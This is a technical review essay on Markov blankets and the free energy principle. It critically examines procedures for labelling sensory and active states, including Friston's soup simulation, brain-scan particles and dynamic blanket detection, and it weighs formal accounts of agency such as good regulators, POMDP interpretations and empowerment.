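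Améndola, Boege and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Identifiability of Graphical Continuous Lyapunov Models*, ask when the arrows can be recovered from snapshots. If the noises are independent and of known strength, and there are no loops of influence, they can recover the direction of a three-variable chain. Their example has the same covariances as the chain E → B → M from earlier. If we fit the backward chain M → B → E to those numbers, we can match five of the six variances and covariances, but the covariance between E and B comes out at 0.40 instead of 0.50. In a Bayesian network, both directions would fit, as they did for the sugar and the enzyme.

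Two connected variables with no links to anything else are an exception, which is why A could be a sensor or an actuator in the system from Biehl and colleagues. Assuming there are no loops is also a serious limitation here, because perception and action form a loop.

In *Identifiability and Estimation in Continuous Lyapunov Models*, Recke and Hansen (2026) drop the restriction on loops but require the noise to be non-Gaussian. They prove that the steady state then determines J for almost all strengths, as long as the graph of possible influences is connected. Their method uses features of the distribution beyond its covariances, such as skew.

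These results don't contradict the point about the film, because each depends on an assumption that rules out the reversed version. The reversed form of the chain E → B → M, for example, has direct influences of about −0.07 between its two ends, so it isn't a chain. Someone with independent reasons to expect few influences can legitimately infer their direction from snapshots, but the inference is only as good as those reasons.

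### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for relativism in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that we can judge whether a system has each of these properties only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior commitments about what to count.

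Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may use it as part of their body or treat it as an object, depending on what they are doing. For the source of action, they rely on research into discovering agents in causal models by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who say the result depends on the choice of variables. The two electrodes are a small example of this, because the active state is plain when we use S and A but hidden when we use u and v.

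Goals are harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "wants the room at 20 degrees", and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Adaptivity is similarly hard to identify. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

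I think this argument is much stronger for goals and adaptivity than for the direction of influence. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another and agree on what stays the same. The sensory–active split allows similar conversions. Switching sides swaps the sensory and active labels, changing the blanket's coordinates doesn't change the test equation, and the matrix exponential converts from continuous time to any sampling interval. Abel and colleagues give no such rules for goals, and say that their frames still need a mathematical definition.

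They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from its being a choice. In one of their examples, a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. If we model only the wall, we might treat the fall as the wall's own doing. Adding the ball to the model corrects this mistake, and we can confirm by experiment that the larger model is better, because the wall stays up if we stop the ball.

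However, in some disagreements about variables, no experiment will show that one description left something out. The different descriptions of a driver's actions, for example, can all be accurate. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

### What is fixed once the choices are made

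Once two researchers agree on the variables, which of them form the boundary, the time scale, and which side is the inside, they can test whether a given boundary state is sensory or active, and the result doesn't depend on which label they prefer. They can hold everything else fixed, change an external variable, and see whether the boundary state responds within the agreed time. Then they can do the same with an internal variable. A state that responds only to external variables is sensory, and one that responds only to internal variables is active.

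If a boundary variable responds to both internal and external states, modelers can use the test equation to check whether recombining the boundary variables would separate the two influences, at least where the system is close to linear. If the variable responds to neither, they can label it either sensory or active.

Whether a quantity counts as sensory can depend on the time scale chosen. For example, the number of occupied receptors on a cell is sensory over seconds, because a rise in sugar outside the cell increases it within a second, before a change in the cell's internal chemistry can affect it. Over several hours, the cell can make new receptors and remove old ones, so the number depends on both the inside and the outside of the cell.

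## Procedures for finding sensory and active states, and what they assume

Before researchers can test a boundary state by intervening on it, they need to know which variables form the boundary and which side is the inside. A procedure that starts from a simulation or a recording must either infer these or assume them. Proponents of the free energy principle have tried such procedures on a simulated soup, a brain scan and several toy systems.

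### A cluster in the soup

The oldest attempt uses Friston's simulation of a primordial soup of 128 subsystems, which can influence each other's chemistry when they are less than one unit apart. He simulated the soup in steps of 1/512 of a second and built a matrix G from the last 256 seconds. The entry in row j and column i is 1 if subsystem i influenced subsystem j at least once in that period, and 0 otherwise. Friston had prevented a third of the subsystems from influencing any others, so their columns contain only zeros.

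He then calculated

N = G + Gᵀ + GᵀG.

Let χ be a vector with a 1 for each subsystem in a group and a 0 for every other subsystem. Gχ picks out the group's children, Gᵀχ its parents, and GᵀGχ the parents of its children. The subsystems outside the group that have non-zero entries in Nχ therefore form its blanket.

Friston scored every subsystem using the principal eigenvector of N, which gives a high score to subsystems with many links to other high scorers. He made the eight highest scorers internal, which put 38 subsystems in the blanket and left 82 outside. He then classed each of the 38 as sensory if any of the 82 influenced it, and as active otherwise.

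This procedure produces the one-way influence pattern in any network. Suppose an internal subsystem influences some blanket subsystem. Anything else that influences the same blanket subsystem is a co-parent, so it is already in the blanket or the inside. Nothing external is left to influence that subsystem, which makes it active. Internal subsystems therefore never influence sensory ones, and the other three missing influences follow directly from the definitions. (Friston's labelling rule alone doesn't guarantee this if we choose the boundary in some other way.)

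The procedure deals with a state that both sides drive, such as the temperature of the patch of skin, by moving the boundary outwards. If the blood is internal, the skin's temperature is a child of the blood and the air is a co-parent, so the air joins the blanket. The skin is then active, and the air is sensory if the weather drives it.

Eight subsystems chosen at random would also have the pattern, so finding it in the soup is no evidence that the soup organised itself into something like an agent.

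When influences are reciprocal, the labels show only how far a subsystem is from the inside. Suppose nine subsystems sit in a row, each influencing its immediate neighbours. Number 5, in the middle, gets the highest score. If we choose one internal subsystem, it is number 5, with 4 and 6 active and 3 and 7 sensory. If we choose three, then 4, 5 and 6 are internal, 3 and 7 are active, and 2 and 8 are sensory. Number 3 changes from sensory to active although the influences stay the same. This layering, with active subsystems beneath sensory ones, probably explains much of the soup's resemblance to a cell.

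Bruineberg and colleagues, who reproduced the result with Friston's code, object that he chose the size of the internal set arbitrarily. They also object that he ignored mechanical forces. This matters for the sensory and active labels because the silenced subsystems still push their neighbours, so if pushes counted as influences, every influence in the soup would run both ways. Bruineberg and colleagues state the labelling rule as Hipólito and colleagues do, starting from the parents and children of the internal states. Under that version, a neighbour with a reciprocal link to the internal states would be both sensory and active.

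The time window is another choice. A single moment of contact during the 256 seconds (131,072 steps) counts as much as constant contact, so for the same eight internal subsystems, a longer window could enlarge the blanket but not shrink it.

Friston remarks that no simulation ever produced a silenced internal subsystem. The scoring helps explain this, because a silenced subsystem has no children, so N links it only to its parents and it tends to get a low score.

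He then tested whether the inside carries information about the outside. He summarised the last 512 seconds of internal chemistry in 32 patterns and used them to predict how each external subsystem moved. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which breaks any link to the inside. Five of the 82 external subsystems were more predictable than any in the reversed data, and the most predictable was the one farthest from the cluster.

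Friston puts the probability of five such results by chance at 0.00052, but that is the probability of more than five. The probability of five or more is about 0.003. Both figures assume that the 82 subsystems move independently, although they affect each other's motion.

The larger problem is that this test shows only that M and E are dependent, not that the blanket screens them off from each other. It also doesn't compare the chosen cluster with any other set of eight subsystems.

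### Particles in a brain scan

The influences between parts of a simulation are already known, but researchers have to estimate those in a brain. In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) did this using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned one person 360 times, 3.22 seconds apart, while the person looked at moving dots, still dots or a fixed point. They combined neighbouring points in the images into 1,024 signals and fitted a linear model of how the signals influence each other, allowing for the delay between brain activity and blood flow.

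With 1,024 signals there are more than a million possible influences, but the scans contain fewer than 370,000 numbers, so the result depends heavily on prior assumptions. Friston and colleagues excluded links longer than 32 mm, measuring distance as if one hemisphere lay on top of the other, so that mirror-image regions counted as close. They then treated the remaining links in pairs, from i to j and from j to i, because connections between brain regions almost always run both ways. Removing either both links in a pair or neither eliminated nearly 60% of the remaining links.

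The next steps resemble those in the soup. The procedure takes a densely connected signal as internal and finds its blanket. Together these form a particle, and the procedure starts again with the remaining signals. Each signal can belong to only one particle, so the order in which the procedure finds the particles affects the result. The researchers allowed one internal signal per particle at this level and obtained 57 particles. They then discarded the internal signals, summarised each blanket by up to eight of its slowest patterns of activity, and repeated the procedure on the resulting 296 patterns. This gave five particles, and a further round gave one.

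Friston and colleagues define the sensory and active labels by a pattern of one-way influences. But they removed links only in pairs, so every influence at the first level has a counterpart in the other direction. The two can differ in strength, but the labels don't depend on strength.

As with the nine subsystems in a row, the active signals are then linked directly to the internal signal, and the sensory signals are one step further out. One particle in the visual cortex has one internal, 29 active and 44 sensory signals, an arrangement the researchers compare to a fried egg. This is the chain E–S–A–M, and Biehl and colleagues doubted that the names were appropriate for it.

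The final particle has eight internal states towards the front of the brain, 24 sensory states towards the back, and no active states. These 32 are all the states at that level, so no brain state is left to be external. The dots on the screen were outside the brain, but the procedure didn't sort them. The position of the sensory states may still look meaningful, since the main visual areas are at the back of the brain.

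The study doesn't test whether the blankets screen anything off, and that wasn't its main purpose. Friston and colleagues had hoped to develop a practical way of dividing up brain scans, but they found the theory too complicated for that, including the question of whether the division is unique. They present the work as a case study. Its main finding is that activity fades more slowly at coarser levels, over about ten seconds at the coarsest and one second at the finest. Because the scans were more than three seconds apart, some of the estimated links could also be indirect influences that took effect between scans.

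### Labels that change with time

In the soup and the brain study, each element keeps its label for the whole analysis. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, lets an element's label change from one moment to the next.

Its model has two layers. The upper layer contains a few hidden variables that summarise the environment (E), the blanket (b) and the object (M). Their next values are a linear function of their present values plus noise:

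x′ = Kx + c + noise.

Here x lists all the hidden variables, c is a constant, and the matrix K allows these influences:

| Direct influence | from E | from b | from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| on E | allowed | allowed | none |
| on b | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| on M | none | allowed | allowed |

The lower layer contains the elements that a researcher can measure, such as the balls in a toy or points along a fuse. At each moment every element has one label: environment, blanket or object. The label determines which group of hidden variables generates the element's measurements. An element can't pass from environment to object without first belonging to the blanket.

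The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the hidden variables, and scores each solution by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the highest-scoring solution.

They tried it on four simulated systems:

- Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. The most common solution labelled the moving balls as the object, the nearly still ones as the environment, and balls in the middle of a collision as the blanket. The second most common labelled the still balls as the blanket, with the ball on one side as the object and the one on the other side as the environment.
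- For the burning fuse, the algorithm learned from 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 times. The burning zone became the object, its front and back edges the blanket, and the rest of the fuse the environment. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part as the object, but these scored lower.
- The Lorenz model was a single moving point with three coordinates. The algorithm called it "object" on one side of its path, "environment" on the other, and "blanket" in between.
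- The last system was a set of simulated particles that gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five. These were the initial disorder, the membrane before and after it grew rotating arms, and the nucleus before and after it tightened.

The fuse result is an advance on fixed labels because the flame keeps its identity while the material in it changes. In the other results, the labels correspond only loosely to objects. The Lorenz model has only one object, and the labels mark stages of its motion. In the cell, one membrane counts as two objects because its behaviour changed.

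The results for the fuse also fit poorly with the idea that the inside tracks the outside. The environment's hidden variables followed the flame's position, while the flame's own variables mostly followed how much heat it released.

Beck and Ramstead concede that a blanket alone can't identify an object, because every element has one at every moment. They therefore add a preference for the labels that give the simplest account of the whole system. They say good labels are useful for prediction and compressing data, and don't claim any "metaphysical significance" for them. This is close to the view that the modeller sets the interface. But they warn against using their fitted models for prediction, partly because a linear model treats every nonlinear effect as noise.

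### Why the blanket stays undivided

Dynamic blanket detection does not label states as "sensory" or "active". Under K, the environment and the object can both influence the same blanket variables. As the two-coin example showed, such a blanket may not screen off the two sides from each other.

One could try to divide the blanket after fitting the model. The blocks K_bE and K_bM contain the directions in which the environment and the object push the blanket, so a researcher could check whether

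K_bEᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ K_bM = 0,

where Σ_b is the covariance of the blanket's noise. This is the discrete-time form of the test for whether a blanket splits into sensory and active parts with independent noise. Beck and Ramstead don't apply it.

The test would often fail. In the fuse example, the environment, the blanket and the object were each allowed four dimensions. If the environment used all four independently, it could push the blanket in every direction, leaving no combination of blanket variables that only the object drives. Treating nonlinear effects as noise would also make Σ_b, and therefore the test, unreliable.

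*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026), a follow-up, keeps the same three labels and adds requirements to the algorithm. A designer specifies what the surface of a product should do, and the score falls when the blanket's predicted behaviour misses a target by more than a set tolerance. The aim is to infer what kind of object would meet the requirements, rather than assume from the start that it will be a cup. Possati notes that if the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the kind of surface. That suits a designer, but a biologist trying to discover a cell's boundary would have to leave such requirements out.

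*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes looking for several overlapping blankets, one for each process that maintains an organism, and argues that they shouldn't be identified from the shape of the influence graph alone. This would make biological knowledge an explicit input.

### What each procedure needs

For comparison, the table also includes two approaches that take more as given: Hipólito and colleagues' labelling of known neuron equations, and causal blankets.

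| Procedure | Variables supplied | Time scale supplied | Number of parts supplied | How the inside is chosen | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (Friston) | Chemical influences among 128 subsystems | Any contact within 256 seconds | One cluster with eight internal subsystems | Highest eigenvector scores | Members of the cluster and its blanket; sensory and active labels |
| Brain scan (Friston and colleagues) | 1,024 signals, with a distance limit and two-way links | One scan every 3.22 seconds | Number of internal states per particle | Densest connections | Strengths of influence; particles; sensory and active labels |
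| Dynamic blanket detection (Beck and Ramstead) | Measurements of each element | Recording interval | Maximum number of objects; number of hidden variables | Best-scoring labels, though object and environment can trade places | Changing labels for environment, blanket and object; no sensory or active states |
| Detection with requirements (Possati) | Measurements and design targets | Recording interval | Three kinds of label | Fit to the data and the targets | Environment, blanket and object; no sensory or active states |
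| Known neuron equations (Hipólito and colleagues) | Named variables and their equations | Continuous time | Four groups of states | The researcher names it | Which variables can be sensory or active |
| Causal blankets | Records of two processes | Recording interval | Two processes | The researcher names it | Sensory and active states, as summaries of the two records |

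## What the split does and does not establish about agency

We can describe the inside of a system as inferring the outside even when the blanket is undivided. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states lets us also say that the system acts, because part of its boundary responds to the inside and can change what another part senses. Most writers in this debate think an agent needs something like this, but they disagree about how much else it needs.

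### Active states as control

Da Costa and colleagues make the most detailed case for treating active states as actions. They assume that the stationary density is Gaussian and that M and E are independent given the present values of S and A. They also assume that whenever two blanket states lead to the same average internal state, they lead to the same average external state, so each average internal state corresponds to only one average external state.

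For a given sensory state s, the average active state is

a(s) = Σ_AS Σ_S⁻¹ s,

where Σ_AS is the covariance of A with S, and Σ_S is the variance of S. Together with the average internal state, a(s) minimises the cost

xᵀKx,

where x lists S, A and M, and K is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Engineers use costs of this form to design controllers. The cost grows as the variables move away from a target of zero, and K determines how much each deviation counts. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal.

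The simulation has two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables. When the sensory state is improbably high, the active state rises to push it back down. The solenoidal flow at first carries the active state away from a(s), the supposedly optimal action, but it also helps the system settle sooner.

Da Costa and colleagues extend the result to PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control, the most common kind in industry. A PID controller for an oven responds to the present temperature error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. They write the sensory signal as a function of three linked variables that play these roles. If the function is linear, the active and internal states appear to steer all three towards zero. But a(s) still depends only on the present value of the signal. An oven that has been ten degrees too cool for an hour would therefore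 get the same average response as one that has just become ten degrees too cool, whereas a real PID controller would heat the first oven harder.

A more serious problem is that the result doesn't require A to affect anything. Let S be the temperature of a probe, and let A follow it:

dS/dt = −S − gA + noise
dA/dt = S − A + noise

The noise in A is a tenth as strong as the noise in S, and E and M fluctuate independently of everything else, so all the assumptions hold. If g is 0, A is only a pointer on a dial, but if g is 1, a high A cools the probe and a low A heats it.

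| System | Average action a(s) | Variance of S | Variance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer (g = 0) | 0.50 s | 1 | 0.60 |
| Controller (g = 1) | 0.29 s | 0.775 | 0.325 |

Both systems minimise a cost function of the required form, and the pointer responds more strongly to S than the controller does. But only the controller makes the temperature steadier. We learn this by comparing the system with and without the link from A to S, which we can't do from a single stationary density.

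A system also easily counts as having "preferences", since its target is its average state. A patient whose blood pressure has settled at a dangerous level would count as preferring that level.

### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues accept that a blanket alone doesn't make an agent. They classify particles by whether they have active states, how noisy they are, and whether their active states feed back directly on their internal states.

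| Kind of particle | Active states | Noise in S, A and M | Direct influence of A on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | none | allowed | not applicable |
| Active | some | allowed | allowed |
| Conservative | some | negligible | allowed |
| Strange | some | negligible | none |

An inert particle may appear to infer its surroundings, but it has no active states through which anyone could find out whether it does. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They say that claims about inference can concern only active particles, and that this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind.

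The classification depends on the level of description, though. The single particle that Friston's group found at the coarsest level of their brain scan had 24 sensory states and no active ones, so it would be inert.

The path version of the theory describes only the internal states of a noisy particle as minimising free energy. If a random twitch moves someone's hand, the hand's position reveals something about the muscles that the senses may have missed, so A and E remain dependent given S. Without noise in the particle, the sensory path determines what A and M do, and the theory describes both as minimising free energy.

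Friston and colleagues show that the most likely behaviour of a conservative particle then minimises an expected free energy:

expected cost − expected information gain.

The cost of a sensory path is how improbable it is for that particle. The information gain is how much the senses will reveal about the outside. In the tiger problem, the first listen should yield about 0.39 bits about the tiger's location, and the second about 0.21. Listening therefore becomes less worthwhile as the agent learns, even though its cost stays the same. Ramstead and colleagues call it "active inference" when active states follow a path of least expected free energy.

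Friston and colleagues associate agency with strange particles. A strange particle's internal states depend directly only on its sensory states and on themselves, so the particle has to infer its own actions along with everything else outside. In their example, a fish seems to an observer to be searching for food, but from the fish's point of view, the water happens to carry it in a way that delivers food to its mouth. They suggest that a particle would need a further layer of beliefs to recognise that it is the one acting.

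In one simulation, an agent inspects a picture of a face through eight eye movements. It considers three hypotheses, that the face is upright, inverted or rotated, and each time looks where it expects to learn most. The programmers supplied the hypotheses and the rule for choosing where to look, so the agent's apparent curiosity doesn't show that a natural system with the same missing influences would be curious.

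Whether a particle is strange can also depend on how we write its equations. In the version of the tiger problem with a memory M, the agent updates M using its last action, so A directly influences M and the agent isn't strange. But if the agent follows a fixed rule, its previous memory determines its last action, so we can rewrite the update to use only S and the previous memory. This removes the influence of A on M without changing what the agent does. (The sounds are noisy, but Friston and colleagues allow sensory noise to count as part of the outside.) If agency depended on the absence of this influence, we could give the agent agency just by rewriting its equations.

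### Pendulum clocks and thermostats

Another worry is that very simple systems qualify as agents. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to their own theory in *The Markov blankets of life*, using Christiaan Huygens's observation that two pendulum clocks hung from the same movable beam fall into step. They treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the pendulums. Once the clocks are synchronised, each pendulum's motion carries information about the other's, so Kirchhoff and colleagues describe each clock as inferring the other. They call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the clocks autonomous.

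They argue that autonomy requires "adaptive active inference", in which a system models how its possible actions would turn out and selects among them. An animal that can't swim needs to represent what would happen if it went into the river, without trying it. If the pendulums could do this, they would look for beams whose small movements indicated that other pendulums were attached.

The clocks are a poor test of the sensory–active split. Kirchhoff and colleagues label position as active and velocity as sensory, and say they are using both terms very broadly. If these are the position and velocity of the beam, neither label fits the one-way influence pattern. Both pendulums push the beam, so both directly change its velocity, and neither directly changes its position. By the test for splitting a linear blanket, recombining position and velocity would not help, because both pendulums directly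 affect the same variable.

A thermostat is a better test of whether the split is enough for agency. The room affects its sensor, the switch controls the heater, and the switch affects the sensor only through the heater and the room. The thermostat therefore has the split, but it doesn't consider what would happen if it did something else. Friston and colleagues say it shows only a weak sort of sentient behaviour. The objection therefore holds against the claim that the split is enough for agency, but Kirchhoff and colleagues don't make that claim.

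Their explanation of what the clocks lack is less convincing. They say the pendulums are bound by their present state because they form a Markov chain, whereas living things can free themselves from their immediate conditions. But the tiger agent and its environment also form a Markov chain if we include the agent's memory in the state. An agent can plan for next week only because its present state contains the plan. The clocks differ from the agent in what their internal states represent.

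Adaptive inference is also hard to recognise from behaviour alone. The five-setting counter from the tiger problem makes the same choices as an agent that works out the consequences of each option, at least until the problem changes.

### Decision rules, beliefs and goals

Critch's definition of a living system also requires the inside and the boundary to carry out a decision-making process together, one that keeps the whole arrangement going, including the process itself. This rules out a thermostat, which does nothing to preserve its own casing. It also seems to rule out a homing missile, which senses its target and steers towards it but destroys its own boundary when it gets there. Self-preservation may be a good mark of life, but some things pursue goals without preserving themselves.

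Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set conditions on beliefs and goals instead. They start with a machine that receives inputs, updates an internal state and produces outputs that depend on that state. To interpret the machine as an agent, we need a POMDP and a map from its internal states to beliefs about the hidden state, such that:

- after each input, the belief assigned to the new internal state is the one that Bayes' rule gives
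- each output is an optimal action for the POMDP, given the current belief.

The five-setting counter meets both conditions. Its settings correspond to probabilities of about 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Each new sound moves the counter to the setting given by Bayes' rule, and the counter's choices are the best ones for the problem's rewards. So the counter has beliefs and a goal under this interpretation.

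These conditions concern only the machine and don't require its beliefs to be true. If we moved the counter to a building where listening is 65% reliable, it would open doors far too early. We could still interpret it as solving the 85% problem, because its choices would be right if its beliefs were true. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its internal states influence a hidden world. Such "actions" exist only in the interpretation, so this way of attributing beliefs doesn't require real active states.

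Their conditions also allow trivial interpretations. In a POMDP with one hidden state and a reward of zero for everything, only one belief is possible, so every update is correct. Every action is also optimal, so any machine can be said to solve the problem. A meaningful claim of agency therefore needs a problem that some behaviour would fail to solve.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. Biehl and Virgo ask instead whether the interpretation is consistent with the system's dynamics. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) pursues the same programme but interprets only a system's outward behaviour, without referring to its internal states.

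### Regulators and doorstops

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original theorem established less than this, and proves a different version. It deals with deterministic systems and starts from a chosen set of "good" combinations of agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a group of combinations that the system never leaves once it starts in one of them.

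A thermostat can illustrate how this leads to beliefs. Suppose it keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19, turns it off at 21, and doesn't change it at 20.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
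| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

These four combinations lead only to one another, so the thermostat is a good regulator. Let each thermostat state stand for the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state. The belief is "19 or 20" when the heater is on and "20 or 21" when it is off.

The thermostat's beliefs change consistently with what it senses. If the heater is on and the thermostat senses 21 degrees, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21. Its belief becomes "20 or 21", which is less precise but still correct. Virgo and colleagues count this as consistent because they allow a reasoner to forget details. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met.

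The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, which corresponds to a single belief, that everything is as it should be, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A detective needs sensory states to take in clues and active states to look for more. The split therefore makes a more interesting model possible, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between the doorstop and the detective.

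They also say that an observer has to choose which system to treat as an agent, where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. Once the observer has made these choices, the dynamics determine whether the interpretation works.

### Being affected and having an effect

Abel and colleagues set aside beliefs and goals and measure only how much an agent and its environment affect each other. The quantity they use builds on directed information. For a sequence of observations O and a sequence of actions A, it adds up terms of the form

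I(O so far; next A | A so far).

Each term is the number of bits of information that the observations provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. The sum of these terms is the agent's plasticity. Swapping O and A in the formula gives the agent's empowerment, which is why each side's plasticity equals the other's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period. Their sum is the information that the action and observation sequences share, which can't exceed what either sequence could carry. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, chance alone controls the light, so the mouse can learn from it but can't affect it. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms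 between, the more the mouse can control the light, the less it can learn from it.

Abel and colleagues' proposed test for agency, that both quantities are above zero, rules out a doorstop and the pointer on a dial, which responds to the temperature but has no effect on it. But it also rules out any agent that uses a fixed rule to choose every action from its past observations. Someone who knows those observations already knows the actions, so the actions add nothing to a prediction of what comes next, and the agent's empowerment is zero. The tiger counter would therefore fail the test, although opening a door changes what happens.

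Abel and colleagues also define a potential version of empowerment, which takes the highest value over a set of agents that could have been in the same position. This avoids the difficulty because some agents in the tiger problem choose at random. However, the result describes the position more than the agent in it. A machine that always listens would get the same score as the counter if we compared both with the same set of alternatives.

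The two theories disagree sharply about conservative particles. Such a particle has almost no noise, so its sensory history determines its actions, and its actual empowerment is close to zero. Friston and colleagues regard these particles as the ones whose behaviour looks purposeful, but the particles barely qualify as agents when Abel and colleagues' test is applied to what they actually do.

### What distinguishes the agent from its environment

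Since exchanging the two sides preserves the one-way pattern, we need something else to distinguish the agent from its environment. Beliefs alone are not enough, because in the thermostat example we can reverse the construction and assign beliefs to the room. At 19 degrees the room "believes" that the heater is on, at 21 that it is off, and at 20 it is undecided. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are essentially symmetric, and that calling one side the agent is a stance an observer takes.

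Friston and colleagues propose a physical difference, that conservative particles break the symmetry if the world around them is noisy. The earlier example of a probe and its controller supports a version of this, because the controller and the temperature have opposite effects on each other's variance. With g = 1, the controller lowers the temperature's variance from 1 to 0.775, and the temperature raises the controller's variance from 0.1 to 0.325.

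The direct influences between A and S don't determine which one steadies the other. If the noise in A is ten times as strong as the noise in S, instead of a tenth as strong, the roles reverse even though every direct influence stays the same. A then raises the variance of S from 1 to 3.25, and S lowers the variance of A from 10 to 7.75. In this loop, the less noisy side regulates the noisier one.

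This gives us an asymmetry that we can test by cutting links, and it doesn't depend on which side we call the agent. But the test detects regulation, which is common even in things that few people would call agents. The sea, for example, keeps the air temperature on the coast steadier than it would otherwise be. If its usual effect on the air stopped working, the sea would not switch to another way of steadying the temperature. Whether a system would switch depends on how its internal states respond to what it senses, and the four drift equations restrict only which variables the internal states may respond to.
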